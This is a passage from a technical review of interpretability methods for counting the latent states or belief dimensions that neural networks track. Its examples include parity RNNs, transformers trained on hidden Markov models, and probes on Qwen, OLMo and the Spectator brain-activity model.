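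X also checked whether the clusters behave like the states of a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. In the easy version, knowing the current cluster improved the prediction of the next cluster by 0.104 nats, and also knowing the cluster before it added another 0.011, so a Markov chain is a good but inexact approximation. The gains were 0.032 and 0.005 in the medium version, and essentially zero in the hard version.

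These results don't estimate the number of states, because X gave K-means the true number, four. The transition error can't be used to compare different values of K, since it requires two tables of the same size. An ideal observer's beliefs about four hidden states vary in up to three directions, and K-means would divide those beliefs into five or nine regions as readily as into four. The study tests whether a four-state description fits, and in the medium version that description fits better after training.

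### Merging histories that have the same future

One way to count discrete states without choosing the number beforehand is to merge histories that have the same probability distribution over futures, as in the causal states of a process.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, used this idea on recurrent networks that learned the streaming parity task. The network reads a string of bits and must output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd, and 0 if it is even. Two states are enough, one for odd and one for even. Although the training strings had at most ten bits, a trained network could give correct answers for strings of up to 10,000.

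The researchers extracted the states by recording the hidden vector after each string and treating two vectors as the same state if they were less than a small threshold $\varepsilon$ apart. They found the transitions by feeding the network one more bit from each state. As the network fitted the training data, its states grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string, which makes 2,047 states for strings of up to ten bits. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to an existing state, and the network generalised to strings of any length.

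The resulting machine still had far more than two states, so van Rossem and Saxe reduced it with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for finding the smallest equivalent machine. The algorithm starts with two groups, the states that output 0 and the states that output 1. It splits a group whenever the same next bit takes some of its members to one group and others to a different group. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes one state of the reduced machine. For the parity network, only the original two groups remained.

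The number of distinct activations was therefore much larger than the number of latent states, even in a network that had solved the task. According to the researchers' theory, gradient descent can merge two nearby activations only if they require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. But merging also requires long enough strings, small enough initial weights and enough data, so many equivalent histories keep separate activations. The number of surplus activations therefore depends on training as well as on the task.

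The method doesn't transfer directly to transformers. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw no clear merging in the hidden layer but did see merging in the attention pattern.

### Why "nearly the same" does not define a state

If two histories give a recurrent network exactly the same hidden vector, the same later tokens will produce the same outputs after both. If the two vectors are only within $\varepsilon$ of each other, later tokens may move them further apart, and a state formed by merging them could then have two different successors for the same token.

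Sorting histories into states also requires a transitive relation, meaning that if the first history is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, the first must be equivalent to the third. But being nearly the same is not transitive. In the two-state process, the belief in A is 0.656 after the string 01, 0.740 after a single 1 and 0.777 after 11. With a tolerance of 0.1, the belief after 1 matches both of the others, but those two differ by 0.121 and don't match. Grouping everything within 0.1 of the history 1 therefore gives one state, while starting from 01 gives two because its group leaves out 11.

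Chaining removes the dependence on the starting point. It puts two histories in the same state whenever a series of sufficiently small steps connects them. But the count still depends on the tolerance. For all histories of three or more tokens in the two-state process, chaining gives these results (shorter histories have in-between beliefs that would link some of the groups):

| Tolerance in the belief | Number of states |
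|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 6 |

The count grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. At a tolerance of 0.1, it equals the number of hidden states only by coincidence, because the two groups separate histories that end in 1 from those that end in 0.

Noise makes it harder to choose a tolerance. A tolerance smaller than the noise splits one state into many, while a larger one can merge different states by linking stray points between them. Graded beliefs often have no wide gap between states, which makes the choice harder than in the parity task, where odd and even histories require opposite outputs and the two states are therefore far apart.

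### Patching beliefs about interacting agents

Researchers can test a graded belief without dividing it into states, by editing it and checking whether the predictions change by the right amount. *Beliefs in feedback* did this with transformers trained on two agents that exchange symbols, one based on Mess3 and the other on a two-state process. The study first fitted the last layer's activation $h$ as a sum of contributions from the two beliefs,

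$$h \approx c + E_1 b_1 + E_2 b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the exact beliefs about the agents and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are matrices. To replace the belief about the first agent with a belief $b_1'$ from another sequence, the researchers added $E_1(b_1' - b_1)$ to the activation. They then compared the network's output with the prediction of an ideal observer who held the new belief about the first agent and the old one about the second.

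The edits closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and this target. When the researchers moved a belief only part of the way towards its replacement, the output stayed close to the ideal prediction for the intermediate belief, so the network wasn't just switching between memorised cases.

The researchers had to take the directions from matrices that predict activations from beliefs, because inverting the probes that predict beliefs from activations did not work well enough. They suggest that the probes sometimes rely on low-variance directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. A direction can therefore help decode a belief even if the network makes little use of it.

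Patching also failed for some processes. Edits closed at least 96% of the gap in every setup without a particular two-state process, in which one of the tokens resets the state. When one of the agents was based on that process, edits to the two beliefs closed 74% and 90% of the gap in one arrangement, and 69% and −41% in the other. The −41% means that the edit moved the output further from the target. Removing the part of that edit that overlapped with the other agent's encoding raised the figure to 14%. The amount of overlap doesn't explain the failures, and their cause is still unknown.

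The successful edits are strong evidence that the output depends on the beliefs. But they changed only the last layer, which does not feed into later positions, so they did not test whether the network uses an edited belief to form its next one. The experiment also started from the exact beliefs, so the number of dimensions was known in advance.

### What a transformer with a short window tracks

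A network can predict an HMM well without updating a belief token by token. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a single HMM with three hidden states and three tokens. One layer with one attention head was enough to predict it well, and the head attended mostly to the last six or so tokens.

Dai and colleagues compared this network with a predictor that sees only the last eight tokens. The predictor encodes each token as a one-hot vector of three numbers and computes the logits as a linear function of the resulting 24 numbers. The researchers fitted a linear map that predicts these 24 numbers from the network's post-attention residual stream, then applied the best linear predictor to the result. The combined map was almost identical to the network's own map from the residual stream to the logits. As they lengthened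 the window, the difference between the two maps shrank until the window reached about six tokens, then levelled off.

If the network tracks the window, the size of its state depends on what we count. There are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible windows of eight tokens. A code that stores every token separately varies in 16 directions, two for each token, while an ideal observer's belief varies in only two directions.

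These descriptions can fit almost the same predictions, because the effect of old tokens on the belief fades quickly. In the two-state process, knowing only the last token confines the belief to a range at most 0.153 wide, and knowing the last two, three or four tokens narrows that to at most 0.076, 0.031 or 0.014. Once the last eight tokens are known, earlier ones hardly change the belief, so a window predictor and a belief tracker are nearly impossible to tell apart by their outputs.

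The network's architecture suggests it may not store eight separate tokens. An attention head adds up the vectors it reads, each multiplied by an attention weight. If the weights depend only on how far back a token is, the head computes a tally of the three tokens, with recent ones counting for more. Because the weights sum to one, this tally varies in two directions, the same number as the belief. The current token's own vector adds at most two more, apart from any information about position. The match between the two linear maps doesn't rule out such a tally, because it requires only that the residual stream contain the combination of tokens that the predictor uses. One could test this by finding windows that lead to the same belief and checking whether the network gives them different activations.

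Dai and colleagues also tested pretrained language models on sequences from HMMs. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could recover the belief from the first few layers. But when the process required a long memory, replacing the whole activation at the current position in those layers did not change the prediction as expected. The same kind of replacement worked in later layers. A plausible explanation for the early failure is that later layers still read the earlier positions, which the replacement left unchanged, and rebuild the original belief from them.

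OLMo-2-1B is a clearer case of a belief that can be decoded but isn't used. A probe recovered the belief with a high R², but no replacement moved the output towards the prediction implied by the new belief. Replacing the entire activation at the last layer gives the model's own prediction for the other history, so the failure of even this replacement suggests that the model's predictions don't follow the belief. The model also performed poorly on the task.

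### Counting the components a readout needs

A readout can also give its own count, which is the smallest $k$ for which a probe fitted to the first $k$ principal components of the activations works well enough. Unlike a variance threshold, this method ignores directions that don't help with the chosen target.

The result still depends on the layer and the number of components used. For a three-state HMM, where beliefs vary in two directions, Dai and colleagues found that nine components of Qwen's activations gave a good readout in some early and late layers but not in the middle ones. With 243 components, the readout was nearly perfect from the second layer onwards. The belief had the same two dimensions throughout, so the differences in readout reflect how much other information accounted for more variance than the belief did.

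*State of Mind* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of this kind for Spectator, a model of brain activity. Spectator takes up to three minutes of brain scans from a person watching a film and compresses them into a latent state of 2,048 numbers. It then uses the scans and the film's features to predict how this state will change. A linear probe, fitted separately for each person, translates the latent state into activity in 1,000 brain regions.

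The researchers scored Spectator on several tasks. One was to forecast the next minute of activity. Another was to predict how a person's responses differ between two viewings of the same film, which a model given only the film can't do. With all 2,048 dimensions, Spectator explained 16.0% of the variance in the first task and 5.5% in the second.

The forecasts depend on the latent state. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with the state of someone else watching the same scene, the forecasting score fell to 6.7%, lower than the 9.4% it reached with no brain data. To find out how many dimensions the readout needs, they refitted the probe on the leading principal components of the latent states and left the rest of the model unchanged.

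| Share of the full score | Components for forecasting | Components for comparing viewings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | 48 | 48 |
| 90% | 96 | 128 |

About 100 of the 2,048 dimensions therefore recover 90% of the score. Choosing the components by variance helped. In the comparison of viewings, the top 32 components scored 4.0%, while 32 random dimensions scored 1.5%.

This count is a useful measure of how concentrated the readable information is, but it depends on the task and the probe. Reaching 90% of the score took a third more components for the comparison of viewings than for forecasting, although the model and its latent states were the same. The percentages are also shares of what the probe can predict, so 90% of the forecasting score is only 14.4% of the variance in brain activity. A nonlinear probe, or measurements other than brain scans, might reveal information in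 dimensions that this readout ignores.

The count also depends on the order of the components. If a probe needed only one direction, and that direction was the 96th principal component, the method would count 96 components instead of one. Counting only the directions that the fitted probe uses would avoid this, but the result would still describe the probe rather than what the model uses.

Spectator itself still used all 2,048 dimensions to predict how the state would change. A component that the probe ignores can affect one of the leading components a few steps later, so a model with only the leading 100 components might forecast much worse. The researchers also retrained Spectator with 1,024 dimensions, and its forecasting score fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but they did not report a model retrained with 100 dimensions. Because Spectator's dynamics and readout are linear, one could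 also compute its Hankel singular values, which would account for such delayed effects.
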